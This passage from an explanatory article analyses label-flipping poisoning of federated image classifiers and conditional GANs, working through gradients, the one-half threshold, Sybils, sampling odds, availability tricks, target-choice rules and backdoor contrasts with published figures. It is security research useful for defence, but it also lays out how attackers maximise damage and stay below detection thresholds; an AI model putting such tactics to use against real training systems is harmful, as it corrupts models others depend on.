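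Model size matters for the same reason. With an MNIST model of about 22,000 parameters, Jebreel and colleagues could tell malicious from honest updates by looking at the whole update, but with ResNet18 they had to look at the output layer. Even there, the rows for the other eight classes obscure the difference. In *FL-Defender*, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022) compared 20 ResNet18 updates, four of them poisoned. The output-layer gradients separated the two groups only after principal component analysis reduced them to their two main directions of variation.

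### Clients without the source class

A malicious client has no examples labelled $s$ left, so every example it trains on lowers the source output. But the same is true of an honest client with no source-class data, and such clients are common when data is non-IID.

The two still differ in degree. Take a client with 600 digits, 60 of them 1s, and a model that gives class 1 a probability of 0.90 on the 1s and an average of 0.01 on everything else. The average error for class 1 is then:

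- $-0.001$ if the client is honest
- $0.099$ if it relabels its 1s as 7s
- $0.010$ if it is honest but has no 1s

The malicious client pushes the model's output for 1s down about ten times as hard as the honest client without 1s, because the malicious client has inputs that the model confidently classifies as 1s.

In the extreme case, where each client holds a single digit, malicious updates can resemble those of honest clients that hold the target class. Jebreel and colleagues set up 100 such clients, ten of them with 7s, and had four of those ten relabel their 7s as 1s. The four malicious updates formed a tight group next to those of the honest clients that held 1s. This happens because both kinds of client train only on the label 1, so their gradients are $(p - e_1)h^\top$ and differ only in the probabilities $p$ and features $h$ that the images produce.

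### Several steps before the server averages

A client usually takes many training steps before it sends its update. In Jebreel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a client with 2,500 images trained for three epochs in batches of 32, which comes to 237 steps per round. Tolpegin and colleagues' clients trained for only one epoch per round.

The first step on a flipped example is the largest, because the client starts from a global model that still contradicts the label. Each step then makes the false label more probable and the next error smaller. In the worked example, with $h$ fixed at length 1 and a deliberately large step size of 1, repeated training on the flipped input goes as follows:

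| Steps taken | Probability of source | Probability of target | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

After two steps, the local model already predicts the target class, so each extra epoch changes it less. The total change in a round depends on how far the global model's predictions were from the false label when the round began. Averaging with honest updates then restores some of the source class's probability, so the malicious client starts the next round with a large error again.

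Over several steps, the effect also spreads to the other rows of the output layer. The first step changes these rows equally with either label, but it leaves the honest and flipped models with different weights and features, so their errors differ on every later batch. This may explain why the other rows in Jebreel and colleagues' table differ by 18 degrees and why the flipped update is 19% larger there.

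When clients hold different data, long local training moves each client's model towards a solution that suits its own examples, even without an attacker. Researchers call this client drift. In *Poison to Detect* (2025), some clients deliberately flip a few of their own labels as part of a detection method. The paper's analysis separates the loss of accuracy into a part due to false labels and a part due to drift. It concludes that false labels cause most of the loss when clients' data are nearly IID, and that drift causes most of it when the data are very uneven. The analysis doesn't give its main constant a value, so it can't predict how many points of accuracy are lost to either cause.

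### Why the other classes barely change

A flipped example directly changes two rows of the output layer, but the model also uses those rows to classify every other input. For another input with features $h'$, one flipped step raises the target output by $\eta(1-p_t)\,h^\top h'$, where $h^\top h'$ measures how much the two inputs' features overlap. If the attacker relabels dogs as cats, the model's output for a photograph of a wolf is likely to shift towards "cat" more than its output for a photograph of a lorry.

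The malicious client and the honest clients all have correct labels for the other classes, and these labels counteract this. If the target output rises for images of lorries, the error on those images rises too, and the next training steps push the output back down. The labels contradict one another only on the source class.

An experiment with fixed features shows how well this correction can work. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained only the output layer of an image classifier on simple sketches in ten classes, with ten clients. When all ten clients relabelled their circles as donuts, the final model classified 97.8% of the test circles as donuts, and overall accuracy fell by 9.70 points. Circles made up a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying 97.8% of them would lower overall accuracy by 9.78 points, which means the other nine classes combined lost almost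 no accuracy. The attack could not damage shared features because the earlier layers were frozen, but Tolpegin and colleagues found similarly small side effects when training whole networks.

Since most of a malicious client's labels are correct, most of its update still helps train the model. Perifanis and Pavlidis used cosine similarity to compare each client's update with one the server computed from 1,000 clean sketches. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and label-flipping clients averaged 0.23 to 0.29. No client's update had a negative similarity in any round.

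## How many malicious clients it takes, and in which rounds

To change the model's prediction for a whole class, malicious clients have to outweigh the honest clients that hold examples of that class. A simple calculation puts the threshold at half of the examples in that class. Experiments match this threshold in one case but not in two others, because of how clients train and what data they hold. Timing also matters, because honest training repairs the damage once malicious clients stop taking part.

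### The one-half model

If a share $q$ of source-class inputs have the flipped label, honest and flipped gradients balance when the model gives the source class a probability of $1-q$ and the target class a probability of $q$. The prediction therefore changes to the target class when $q$ passes one half.

In a federated system, each example counts according to the weight of the client that holds it. Suppose client $k$ has weight $v_k$ in the server's average, and a share $r_k$ of its examples truly belong to the source class. If $M$ is the set of malicious clients, then

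$$q = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} v_k r_k}{\sum_{k} v_k r_k} .$$

Under FedAvg, a client's weight is proportional to its number of examples, so $q$ is the share of all source-class examples that the attacker relabels. Clients without source-class examples have $r_k = 0$ and add nothing to either sum, so they do not help protect the class, however many there are.

The number of malicious clients an attacker needs therefore depends on who holds the source class. With ten classes of equal size and clients of equal weight, the formula gives:

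| Honest clients | Data on each malicious client | Malicious clients needed | Share of all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, each with all ten classes | All ten classes | 101 | 50% |
| 100, each with all ten classes | Source class only | 11 | 10% |
| 10, each with one class | Source class only | 2 | 17% |

In the second row, source-class examples make up a tenth of the honest data, so they have the weight of ten clients. Eleven malicious clients that hold only source-class examples outweigh those in the honest data.

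The model makes four assumptions:

- Training continues until the gradients balance.
- Every client takes part in every round.
- Honest and malicious clients hold the same kind of source-class inputs, and the model meets the same kind in use.
- Each client takes one plain gradient step per round, so that averaging updates amounts to averaging gradients.

It also treats every input as a clear case, although ambiguous inputs change sides earlier.

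### Sybils on MNIST

In a system that anyone can join, an attacker can raise $q$ by joining many times under different identities, called Sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) studied this attack in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. They assumed that an attacker can get past any account check by creating false accounts or taking over real ones.

Under FedAvg, an attacker may not need extra identities to gain influence. The server weights clients by their number of examples but can't see the examples, and Fung and colleagues point out that a client can inflate its count by generating more data or copying what it has. For example, if one of 100 clients with 600 images each copies its data until it has 6,000 images, its weight rises from 1% to 9.2%. Giving all clients equal weight prevents this, but each Sybil then gets as much weight as an honest client.

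The experiment used softmax regression on MNIST. Each of ten honest clients held the images of a single digit, and each Sybil held 1s labelled as 7s. In each of 3,000 training rounds, every client took one gradient step on 50 randomly chosen images, and all clients had equal weight.

| Sybils | Share of all clients | $q$ | Recall of 1s | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
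| 0 | 0% | 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 9% | 1/2 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 17% | 2/3 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The one-half model fits these results well. Only one honest client held 1s, so a single Sybil produced an exact tie between the labels 1 and 7. In a tie, small differences between images and between random batches decide each prediction, and the trained model classified some 1s as 1 and others as 7. With two Sybils, the false labels outweighed the true ones by two to one, and the trained model classified no 1s correctly. In a longer series with up to nine Sybils, the attack's success rate under plain averaging also jumped as soon as the Sybils outnumbered the one honest client with 1s.

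The good fit is expected because the experiment closely matches the model's assumptions. All clients trained in every round, each took a single step, and both honest and malicious clients held ordinary MNIST 1s.

Under the formula, two Sybils were enough because they held only the source class, not because each honest client held a single digit. If each honest client had held all ten digits, 1s would still have made up about a tenth of the honest data and carried the weight of one client. Two Sybils holding only 1s would still have had twice that weight. If the Sybils had held an ordinary mixture of digits, eleven of them would have been needed.

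Rare classes are even easier to attack. In other experiments, Fung and colleagues used KDDCup99, a set of about 494,000 records of network traffic in 23 classes. The largest class has over 280,000 records and the smallest has five. If the server weighted clients by their number of examples, six relabelled records would outnumber the honest ones in a class of five. A model might learn such a small class badly even without an attack, but in intrusion detection a rare class may be the one an attacker wants to hide.

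### Fifty clients with evenly divided data

Tolpegin and colleagues studied a system in which the honest majority should have been much safer. Their 50 clients held IID data, so $q$ on average equalled the share of malicious clients. The server sampled five clients in each of 200 rounds and gave their models equal weight. The image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing in ten classes) both converged in fewer than 200 rounds. The results are averages over ten runs.

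According to the one-half model, source recall should fall only modestly until half of the clients are malicious. It fell much sooner:

| Source → target | 4% malicious | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| Airplane → bird | 2.93 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 3.75 | 6.04 | 15 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 3.21 | 7.92 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
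| **Fashion-MNIST** | | | | | | |
| Trouser → dress | 0.42 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42 |
| Coat → shirt | 7.16 | 16 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 2.19 | 7.34 | 9.81 | 19.9 | 39 | 43.4 |

The figures are losses of source recall in percentage points. With one malicious client in 50 (2%), no pair lost more than 1.42 points. The loss for dogs is the same at 40% and 50% because the model's recall for them had already fallen to zero at 40%.

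The averages are rough. A second set of results for 10% malicious clients gives losses of 6.12 points for dogs, 6.28 for airplanes and 9.96 for coats, compared with 7.92, 10.2 and 16 in the table above. Tolpegin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Differences of a few points between two entries, such as the slight fall for coats between 20% and 30%, probably mean little.

The attack stayed targeted on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, with 10% of clients malicious, recall over the eight uninvolved classes changed by at most 0.20 points combined, even less than on CIFAR-10. Recall of the target class rose by 0.25 to 2.59 points.

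An attacker can't easily predict which pair of classes will work best. When Tolpegin and colleagues tested seven shares of malicious clients on CIFAR-10, airplane → bird caused the largest loss of recall in percentage points at four of them, and dog → cat at two. Yet without an attack, the model mistook dogs for cats far more often than airplanes for birds. Airplane → bird caused larger losses partly because airplanes had more recall to lose. With 40% of clients malicious, the model recognised no dogs but still recognised some airplanes.

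### Why a minority was enough

Sampling explains some of the early damage. When only five of 50 clients train, the malicious share varies a great deal from round to round, and sometimes malicious clients form a majority by chance. If 5 of the 50 clients are malicious, the probability that a round includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{45}{5} \Big/ \binom{50}{5} \approx 0.42 .$$

The same counting gives the chance of a malicious majority:

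| Malicious clients among 50 | Rounds with at least one of them | Rounds with three or more out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 42% | 0.5% |
| 10 (20%) | 69% | 5% |
| 15 (30%) | 85% | 15% |
| 20 (40%) | 93% | 31% |

Malicious clients form a majority by chance too rarely to explain the measured losses. Suppose the model stopped recognizing dogs entirely whenever the last round had a malicious majority, and was otherwise unaffected. With 40% of clients malicious, the average loss would be about 21 points (31% of 69), far below the measured 69.2. With 10%, it would be about a third of a point. Malicious clients must therefore do damage even in rounds where they are outnumbered.

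The likely reason is that FedAvg averages trained models, while the one-half model averages single gradients. An honest client has coats and shirts with their true labels, so its local model has to tell them apart, and its prediction for a coat that looks much like a shirt stays uncertain. A malicious client labels all its coats and shirts "shirt", so its model doesn't have to tell them apart, and after a full pass over the data it can predict "shirt" for every such garment with near certainty.

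Consider a difficult coat. Suppose the honest local models give "coat" an output one unit higher than "shirt", which corresponds to a 73% probability if only those two classes matter. The malicious model gives "shirt" an output five units higher, a probability of over 99%. With four honest clients and one malicious client, the average difference is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2 ,$$

so the combined model predicts "shirt". If the server had instead trained on the pooled data until the gradients balanced, a fifth of the coat labels would have been false, and the model would have given this image a 58% probability of being a coat ($0.8 \times 73\%$). It would still have classified the coat correctly. An easy coat, with a difference of three units in the honest models, stays a coat under averaging too, since $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 5 = 1.4$.

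The numbers are invented, and outputs average exactly this way only if all the models have the same earlier layers. No experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues tests the explanation directly, but it fits the difference between coats and trousers. Recall for coats, which resemble shirts, fell 16 points when 10% of clients were malicious, while recall for trousers, which look like little else in Fashion-MNIST, barely fell until that share rose from 20% to 30%.

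### A pretrained model and unevenly held circles

Before testing their circle → donut attack, Perifanis and Pavlidis trained the whole classifier centrally on 40,000 sketches, reaching 97.5% accuracy. The ten clients then trained only its output layer for 50 rounds. All clients took part in every round. Each held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, and the mixture of classes varied widely between clients.

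Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the malicious clients at random for each run, and by chance the five in one run held far fewer circles than the three in another.

| Malicious clients | Share of FedAvg weight | Circles relabelled ($q$) | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
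| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

When half of the clients, with half of the weight, were malicious, the success rate was 0.6% (three of the 500 test circles), the same as without an attack. Three malicious clients that happened to hold most of the circles did change the model. The number of malicious clients therefore ranks these two attacks in the wrong order, while $q$ ranks them correctly.

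The success rate at 64.3% is still puzzling. More than half of the circles were labeled "donut", so under the one-half model most test circles should have been classified as donuts, but only 63 of 500 were.

Unfinished training can't fully explain the low success rate. The rate rose from 11.8% to 12.6% over the last ten rounds, and at that pace the attack would have needed more than 400 further rounds to reach 50%. The frozen layers can't be the main obstacle either, because the attack passed 80% by the seventh round with the same layers frozen when all ten clients relabelled their circles.

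A better explanation is that the false labels may have carried over poorly from the clients' sketches to the test images. To give the clients something to learn, Perifanis and Pavlidis gave them the sketches that the starting model found hardest. Its accuracy was 90.34% on the clients' training data and 97.66% on the test images. The starting model had also trained on 403 of the 500 test circles. The clients therefore trained on conflicting labels for unusual circles, while the test measured predictions for ordinary ones. A flipped example changes the prediction for another input only to the extent that the two share features.

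The optimiser may also have weakened the attack, although Perifanis and Pavlidis don't discuss this. Clients used Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradient. Under plain gradient descent, a client with 300 circles changes the circle row much more than a client with 30. Under Adam, the difference is smaller, so a client's influence depends less on its number of circles and more on its weight in the average. The three malicious clients had 64.3% of the circles but only 34.3% of the weight.

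Each configuration ran once, and no run tested $q$ between 21.4% and 64.3% or between 64.3% and 100%, so the experiment can't locate the threshold for this system. It does show that exceeding one half doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds within 50 rounds. The CIFAR-10 results show that attacks can also do harm below one half.

These results also help explain a disagreement in the literature. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, calls label flipping simple yet effective, but also cites a quantitative study that found dirty-label poisoning largely ineffective in federated systems because averaging can dilute it. Both can be true because dilution depends on honest examples of the source class. The sketch experiment had plenty of these when one client attacked and none when all ten did.

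### The same clients with a backdoor

Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated the runs with a backdoor, using the same groups of malicious clients. Each malicious client picked 20% of its training sketches at random from those not labelled "donut", added a white 32-pixel pattern in a corner of each, and relabelled them "donut". The attack now succeeded if the model classified test sketches of other objects as donuts when they carried the pattern.

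| Malicious clients | Label flipping: success | Backdoor: share of all training sketches with the pattern | Backdoor: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

The backdoor's success grew steadily with the number of altered sketches, even where label flipping failed completely. No honest client held sketches with the pattern, so no correct labels directly contradicted the false ones. In the one-half model, $q$ for such sketches is 1 as soon as a single client attacks. Honest clients' sketches still slow the backdoor, because a circle with the pattern shares most of its features with a circle without it.

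When every client attacked, the order reversed and label flipping did better than the backdoor. No honest clients were left to counteract the label flipping, and the frozen layers could already distinguish circles from donuts. The backdoor depended on whatever traces of its pattern those layers picked up. Its success rate was also still rising when training ended, from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten rounds with five malicious clients.

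Accuracy on normal sketches fell by at most 0.8 points under the backdoor, even with ten malicious clients. It fell by 1.14 points, or 57 test images, under label flipping with only three. The 60 additional circles classified as donuts can explain nearly all of that drop.

### Early poisoning fades

Tolpegin and colleagues also tested attackers who are present for only part of training. They divided training at round 75 because by then accuracy on both datasets had begun to improve more slowly.

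When malicious clients took part only before round 75, source recall dropped during those rounds and then recovered quickly. By the end of training, it was about the same as in models that had never been attacked. A few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer to converge, but they also reached normal levels.

The gradient formula explains why recovery is fast. After a successful attack, the model assigns a low probability to the label "dog" when it is given a dog, so every correctly labelled dog produces a large error and therefore a large correction. Once the malicious clients have gone, their updates no longer counteract those corrections.

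Poisoning that started at round 75 was no more durable. Recall fell sharply in rounds with many malicious clients and rose again as soon as the server sampled fewer of them, sometimes in the next round. Tolpegin and colleagues compared consecutive rounds after round 75. When the number of malicious clients among the five sampled clients rose by three or four, source recall could fall by 40 to 60 points in one round, and it could rise by similar amounts when the number fell by three or four.

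Late poisoning differs from early poisoning because training may stop before honest clients have repaired the damage. In one CIFAR-10 example, the final model's recall on the source class was about ten points lower than without an attack.

*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared label flipping throughout training, only in the middle and only at the end, on eight kinds of model. Flipping in the middle generally had little effect, while flipping at the end or throughout did more damage. The convolutional network suffered most from attacks at the end. The comparison rests largely on accuracy, which is an insensitive measure of an attack on one class, but the agreement across models makes it less likely that the recovery is specific to the two networks that Tolpegin and colleagues trained.

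### The last round

Because recall changes so fast, the composition of the last round has a large effect on the finished model. Tolpegin and colleagues separated their results according to whether the server had sampled any malicious client in round 200:

| Source → target | Recall if all five were honest | Recall if at least one was malicious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 82.45% | 73.90% | 8.55 |
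| Automobile → truck | 89.40% | 77.30% | 12.10 |
| Dog → cat | 73.10% | 57.50% | 15.60 |
| Trouser → dress | 96.25% | 84.32% | 11.93 |
| Coat → shirt | 89.60% | 51.50% | 38.10 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 73.15% | 49.80% | 23.35 |

The average difference was 12.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 on Fashion-MNIST. With the default of 5 malicious clients among 50, 83% of the rounds that include any malicious client include exactly one. A single malicious client among the five in a round could therefore make the model misclassify a large part of a class, if it participates in the right round.

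The table also changes how to interpret the average losses at 10%. If an honest last round leaves almost no damage, the average loss should be about 42% of the difference between the two columns. That gives 6.6 points for dogs (measured averages were 7.92 and 6.12) and 16.1 for coats (measured averages were 16 and 9.96). The match is poorer for trousers (5.1 predicted, about 2.3 measured) and airplanes (3.6 predicted, 10.2 and 6.28 measured), so this is only an approximation. Still, the average loss of eight points for dogs is better understood as a mixture in which most runs end with little or no damage and about four in ten end with a loss of around 16 points.

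If an attacker has few clients, the attack's success thus depends partly on whether one of them happens to train in the last round. A single malicious client among 50 has a 10% chance of being in that round, and with two there is a 19% chance that at least one is.

### Being available more often

An attacker can improve those odds without controlling more clients. Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and on wi-fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. An attacker who keeps malicious phones plugged in and connected gets them sampled more often.

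Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this from round 75 onwards. Their availability parameter $\alpha$ is the probability that each of the five places in a round goes to a malicious client, as long as there are enough malicious clients. They tested values from 0.6 to 0.9 and averaged source recall over the remaining 125 rounds and three runs.

When at least 10% of clients were malicious, making them available more often caused more damage, and source recall could fall by more than 20 points. Under normal sampling, five malicious clients among 50 would fill half a place per round on average and form a majority in one round out of 200. With $\alpha = 0.6$, they would fill three places on average and form a majority in 68% of rounds. With $\alpha = 0.9$, they would form a majority in 99%. In both cases the attacker controls only a tenth of the clients, but $q$ among those that train is well above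 one half.

When fewer than 10% of clients were malicious, their availability made little difference because the attacker had too few to fill a round. Two malicious clients can take at most two of the five places in a round, however often they are online. For the same reason, availability helps the attacker less in systems that sample many more clients per round than the attacker controls.

The malicious share also varies less from round to round when more clients train in each one. When the server samples 5 of 50 clients and a tenth are malicious, the malicious share of a round has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If it samples 500 of 5,000, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and a malicious majority practically never occurs by chance. An attacker with a tenth of the clients would then have close to a tenth of the weight in every round, including the last. The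 large differences that Tolpegin and colleagues measured between one final round and another arise in systems where only a handful of clients train at once.

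## Variants, and the difference from backdoors and scaled updates

Most of the attacks described so far relabel one class as another, both fixed in advance. An attacker can also vary the pair of labels, the number of classes, the source of the examples and their weight in training. Researchers call most of these variants "label flipping" too, although some have a different aim and some are not purely data poisoning.

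### Choosing the pair of labels

The pair of classes that a clean model confuses most is not always the easiest to attack, as the CIFAR-10 results of Tolpegin and colleagues showed. The same was true on Fashion-MNIST. The clean model labelled 118 shirts as T-shirts and only 51 coats as shirts, but flipping coat → shirt reduced recall on the source class more than flipping shirt → T-shirt did at six of the seven shares of malicious clients.

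These comparisons change both the source class and the target class. Measuring how much the target matters requires keeping the source class fixed.

Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022), in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, did this. Their attacker only wants the model to stop recognising the source class, like a person on a watch list who wants a face-recognition system to take them for anyone else. The attacker is free to choose the target, and they tested two rules for doing so, which Xie and colleagues also describe in their survey:

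- **Feature distance.** The attacker runs its images through the global model, averages the feature vectors of each class, and picks the class whose average is closest to that of the source class. This requires examples of every class.
- **Gradient size.** The attacker gives its source-class images each wrong label in turn and picks the label that produces the smallest last-layer gradient. This requires only source-class examples.

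The second rule is closely related to confusion. For one input, the length of the gradient is proportional to the length of the error vector, and

$$\lVert p - e_c\rVert^2 = \lVert p\rVert^2 + 1 - 2p_c .$$

The smallest gradient therefore belongs to the wrong class that the model already considers most likely.

In the experiments, 100 clients held 500 random images each, and ten trained in every round. The attack began after the model converged. The source class was the third class of each dataset (the digit 2, pullovers and birds). The last three columns of the table show attacks that also rescaled the malicious update to the average length of the honest updates.

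| Dataset | Malicious clients | Plain flipping, average target | Rescaled, average target | Rescaled, closest features | Rescaled, smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 8.1% | 5.1% | 38.7% | 55.3% |
| | 5 | 56.9% | 19.1% | 83.2% | 99.6% |
| | 10 | 91.2% | 67.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 14.8% | 21.1% | 69.5% | 3.7% |
| | 5 | 36.4% | 54.8% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| | 10 | 66.9% | 82.8% | 90.2% | 77.2% |
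| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 19.2% | 29.2% | 46.3% | 49.4% |
| | 5 | 32.1% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| | 10 | 39.1% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 70.5% |

The figures are the highest attack success rates within 50 rounds, so they may overstate the effect on a finished model. The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns of rescaled attacks, which differ only in the target. Targeting the class with the closest features was more successful than the average target in all nine cases. The gradient rule did even better in seven cases, but with one malicious client on Fashion-MNIST it did worse than plain flipping.

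This is stronger evidence about the choice of target than Tolpegin and colleagues' three pairs, because the source class stays the same. It is still limited, since Sun and colleagues tested one source class per dataset and report no repeated runs, whereas Tolpegin and colleagues averaged ten. On CIFAR-10 with one malicious client, accuracy on the other nine classes was 59.6% for the average target and 70.9% for the closest one. One client in 100 is unlikely to cause a difference of 11 points in classes it did not attack, so the runs may have differed in other ways. The two findings are compatible. How often a clean model confuses two classes is a poor guide to which source class is vulnerable, but closeness in feature space seems to help in choosing a target for a given source.

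### Flipping several classes, or all of them

In *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022), Gupta, Luo and colleagues had malicious clients relabel three classes as one, either the digits 1, 2 and 3 as 7, or trousers, pullovers and dresses as sneakers. Under the one-half model, this takes no more malicious clients than flipping one class, because the share of false labels within each source class is the same.

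However, the damage is easier to notice. With ten equal classes, misclassifying three can lower overall accuracy by up to 30 percentage points instead of ten. Predictions of the target class also become less reliable. If the model labels every 1, 2, 3 and 7 as 7, only a quarter of its predicted 7s are correct, compared with half when the attacker flips a single class.

Gupta and colleagues ran two series of experiments that differed only in whether the label-flipping clients relabelled one class or three. At most eight of the 40 clients flipped labels, while other malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates or added noise. When the server used the geometric median, a robust aggregation rule, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 10.52 points with one class relabelled and 13.21 with three as the malicious share rose from 12.5% to 47.5%. The extra classes can explain only the 2.7-point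 difference between the two series, and some of that difference may be chance.

A further variant shifts every label by a fixed offset. With $C$ classes numbered from 0,

$$\varphi(y) = (y + k) \bmod C .$$

For digits and a label shift of $k = 1$, every 0 becomes a 1, every 1 becomes a 2, and every 9 becomes a 0. This attack is untargeted because it affects all classes at once, and overall accuracy reflects all of its damage. *PoiCGAN* (2026) similarly distinguishes between assigning examples to a chosen class and altering labels without a set target.

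A fixed offset is much more efficient than random relabelling. It gives all the mislabelled examples in a class the same wrong label, so the one-half threshold still applies. If malicious clients spread their labels evenly over the nine wrong digits, each wrong digit gets only $q/9$ of the labels, and the true label remains the most common until $q$ exceeds 90%.

### Generating the source class

An attacker whose clients hold no source-class examples has nothing to relabel. *PoisonGAN* (2021) gets around this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network learns to produce images that a discriminator network accepts. As Xie and colleagues explain, the attacker uses the global model as the discriminator and trains a generator until the global model assigns its images to the source class. The attacker then gives these images the target label and trains on them.

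Generating source-class images removes the need for source-class data, but the attacker has to train a second network against the global model. Success also depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. A classifier can confidently assign an image to a class that a person wouldn't recognise in it, and false labels on such images may have little effect on how the model classifies real examples.

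*A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024) attributes the limited success of earlier data poisoning attacks to the statistical anomalies they tended to cause. *PoiCGAN* alters both the features and the labels of its generated examples.

### Poisoning an image generator

Label flipping can also affect models that generate images. A conditional GAN takes a label and random numbers and produces an image of that class. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) trained such models with 50 clients and plain FedAvg, without any defence. All clients took part in every round, and between 0 and 50 were malicious. The malicious clients relabelled 3s as 2s in FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer), 3s as 8s in MNIST and cats as dogs in CIFAR-10.

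Label flipping harms the source class in a classifier but the target class in a generator. A classifier trained on 3s labelled 2 fails to recognise 3s, whereas a generator trained on the same data produces 3s when a user asks for a 2.

Shah and Ghosh also tested oversampling, in which malicious clients give relabelled examples $r$ times the normal weight in local training. If a share $\alpha$ of clients is malicious, each relabels all its source-class examples, and the two classes are equally common, they model the images that the generator learns for the target label as a mixture:

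$$\tilde P_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha r}{1 + \alpha r}$$

$P_s$ and $P_t$ are the true distributions of source and target images, and $\beta$ is the poisoning strength. With ten malicious clients out of 50, $\beta$ is 0.17 without oversampling and 0.50 with $r = 5$. Without oversampling, all 50 clients would have to attack to reach 0.50.

This formula somewhat overstates the effect of oversampling, because each client divides its loss by the total weight of its examples. With ten equal classes and $r = 5$, the source class makes up $5/14$, or 36%, of the local loss instead of 10%, so its share grows by a factor of 3.6 rather than 5.

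The main theoretical result uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For small $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s \,\Vert\, \tilde P_t) \approx \mathrm{KL}(P_s \,\Vert\, P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\Vert\, \tilde P_t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\chi^2 ,$$

where $\chi^2$ is a fixed number that measures how different the two classes are. The first quantity falls as the generator's 2s become more like 3s, and Shah and Ghosh treat this fall as the semantic damage. The second measures how far the generator's 2s have moved from real 2s, which a defender might check. Damage grows in proportion to $\beta$, while the warning sign grows with $\beta^2$. If $\chi^2 = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the damage is 0.1 and the warning sign only 0.005. The second quantity starts so slowly because KL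 divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum.

Shah and Ghosh report close agreement between this theory and their experiments, but their figures for FEMNIST do not bear that out:

| Malicious clients | $\beta$, $r=1$ | Distance from 3s | Distance from 2s | $\beta$, $r=5$ | Distance from 3s | Distance from 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
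| 0 | 0 | 221.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 221.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 222.9 | 39.9 | 0.33 | 201.3 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 223.4 | 23.0 | 0.50 | 190.0 | 38.4 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 160.4 | 26.4 | 0.67 | 182.8 | 41.4 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 141.7 | 82.1 | 0.83 | 108.7 | 79.8 |

With five malicious clients and no oversampling, the distance from 2s jumped from 0.4 to 39.9, while the distance from 3s rose slightly instead of falling, so the warning sign appeared before the damage. A quadratic curve through the last value for $r = 1$ would give only about 2.7 at five clients. The jump may occur because the figure for zero malicious clients comes from comparing a clean generator with itself, while the others come from comparing generators from separate training runs, which would differ even without an attack. Oversampling did not always strengthen the attack. With 20 malicious clients, plain flipping brought the generated 2s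 closer to 3s than oversampling did.

Their measurements of image quality are more convincing. They used Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. On FEMNIST with oversampling, making every client malicious raised the distance only from 28.4 to 30.1 over all classes, but from 31.7 to 89.4 for the target label. With just five malicious clients, it had already reached 47.2 for that label. Averaging over all classes hides this damage, just as overall accuracy hides a drop in a classifier's source recall. Checking each class takes one measurement per label, whereas Shah and Ghosh argue that a defender would have to monitor every ordered pair of classes. The check requires real images of each class, which a federated server may not have.

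### How a backdoor differs

Backdoors, which Liang and colleagues also rate High, cause errors on different inputs than label flipping does. Successful label flipping may make a model misclassify any ordinary stop sign, while a successful backdoor attack makes it misclassify only stop signs with a trigger, such as a particular sticker, or with some special property.

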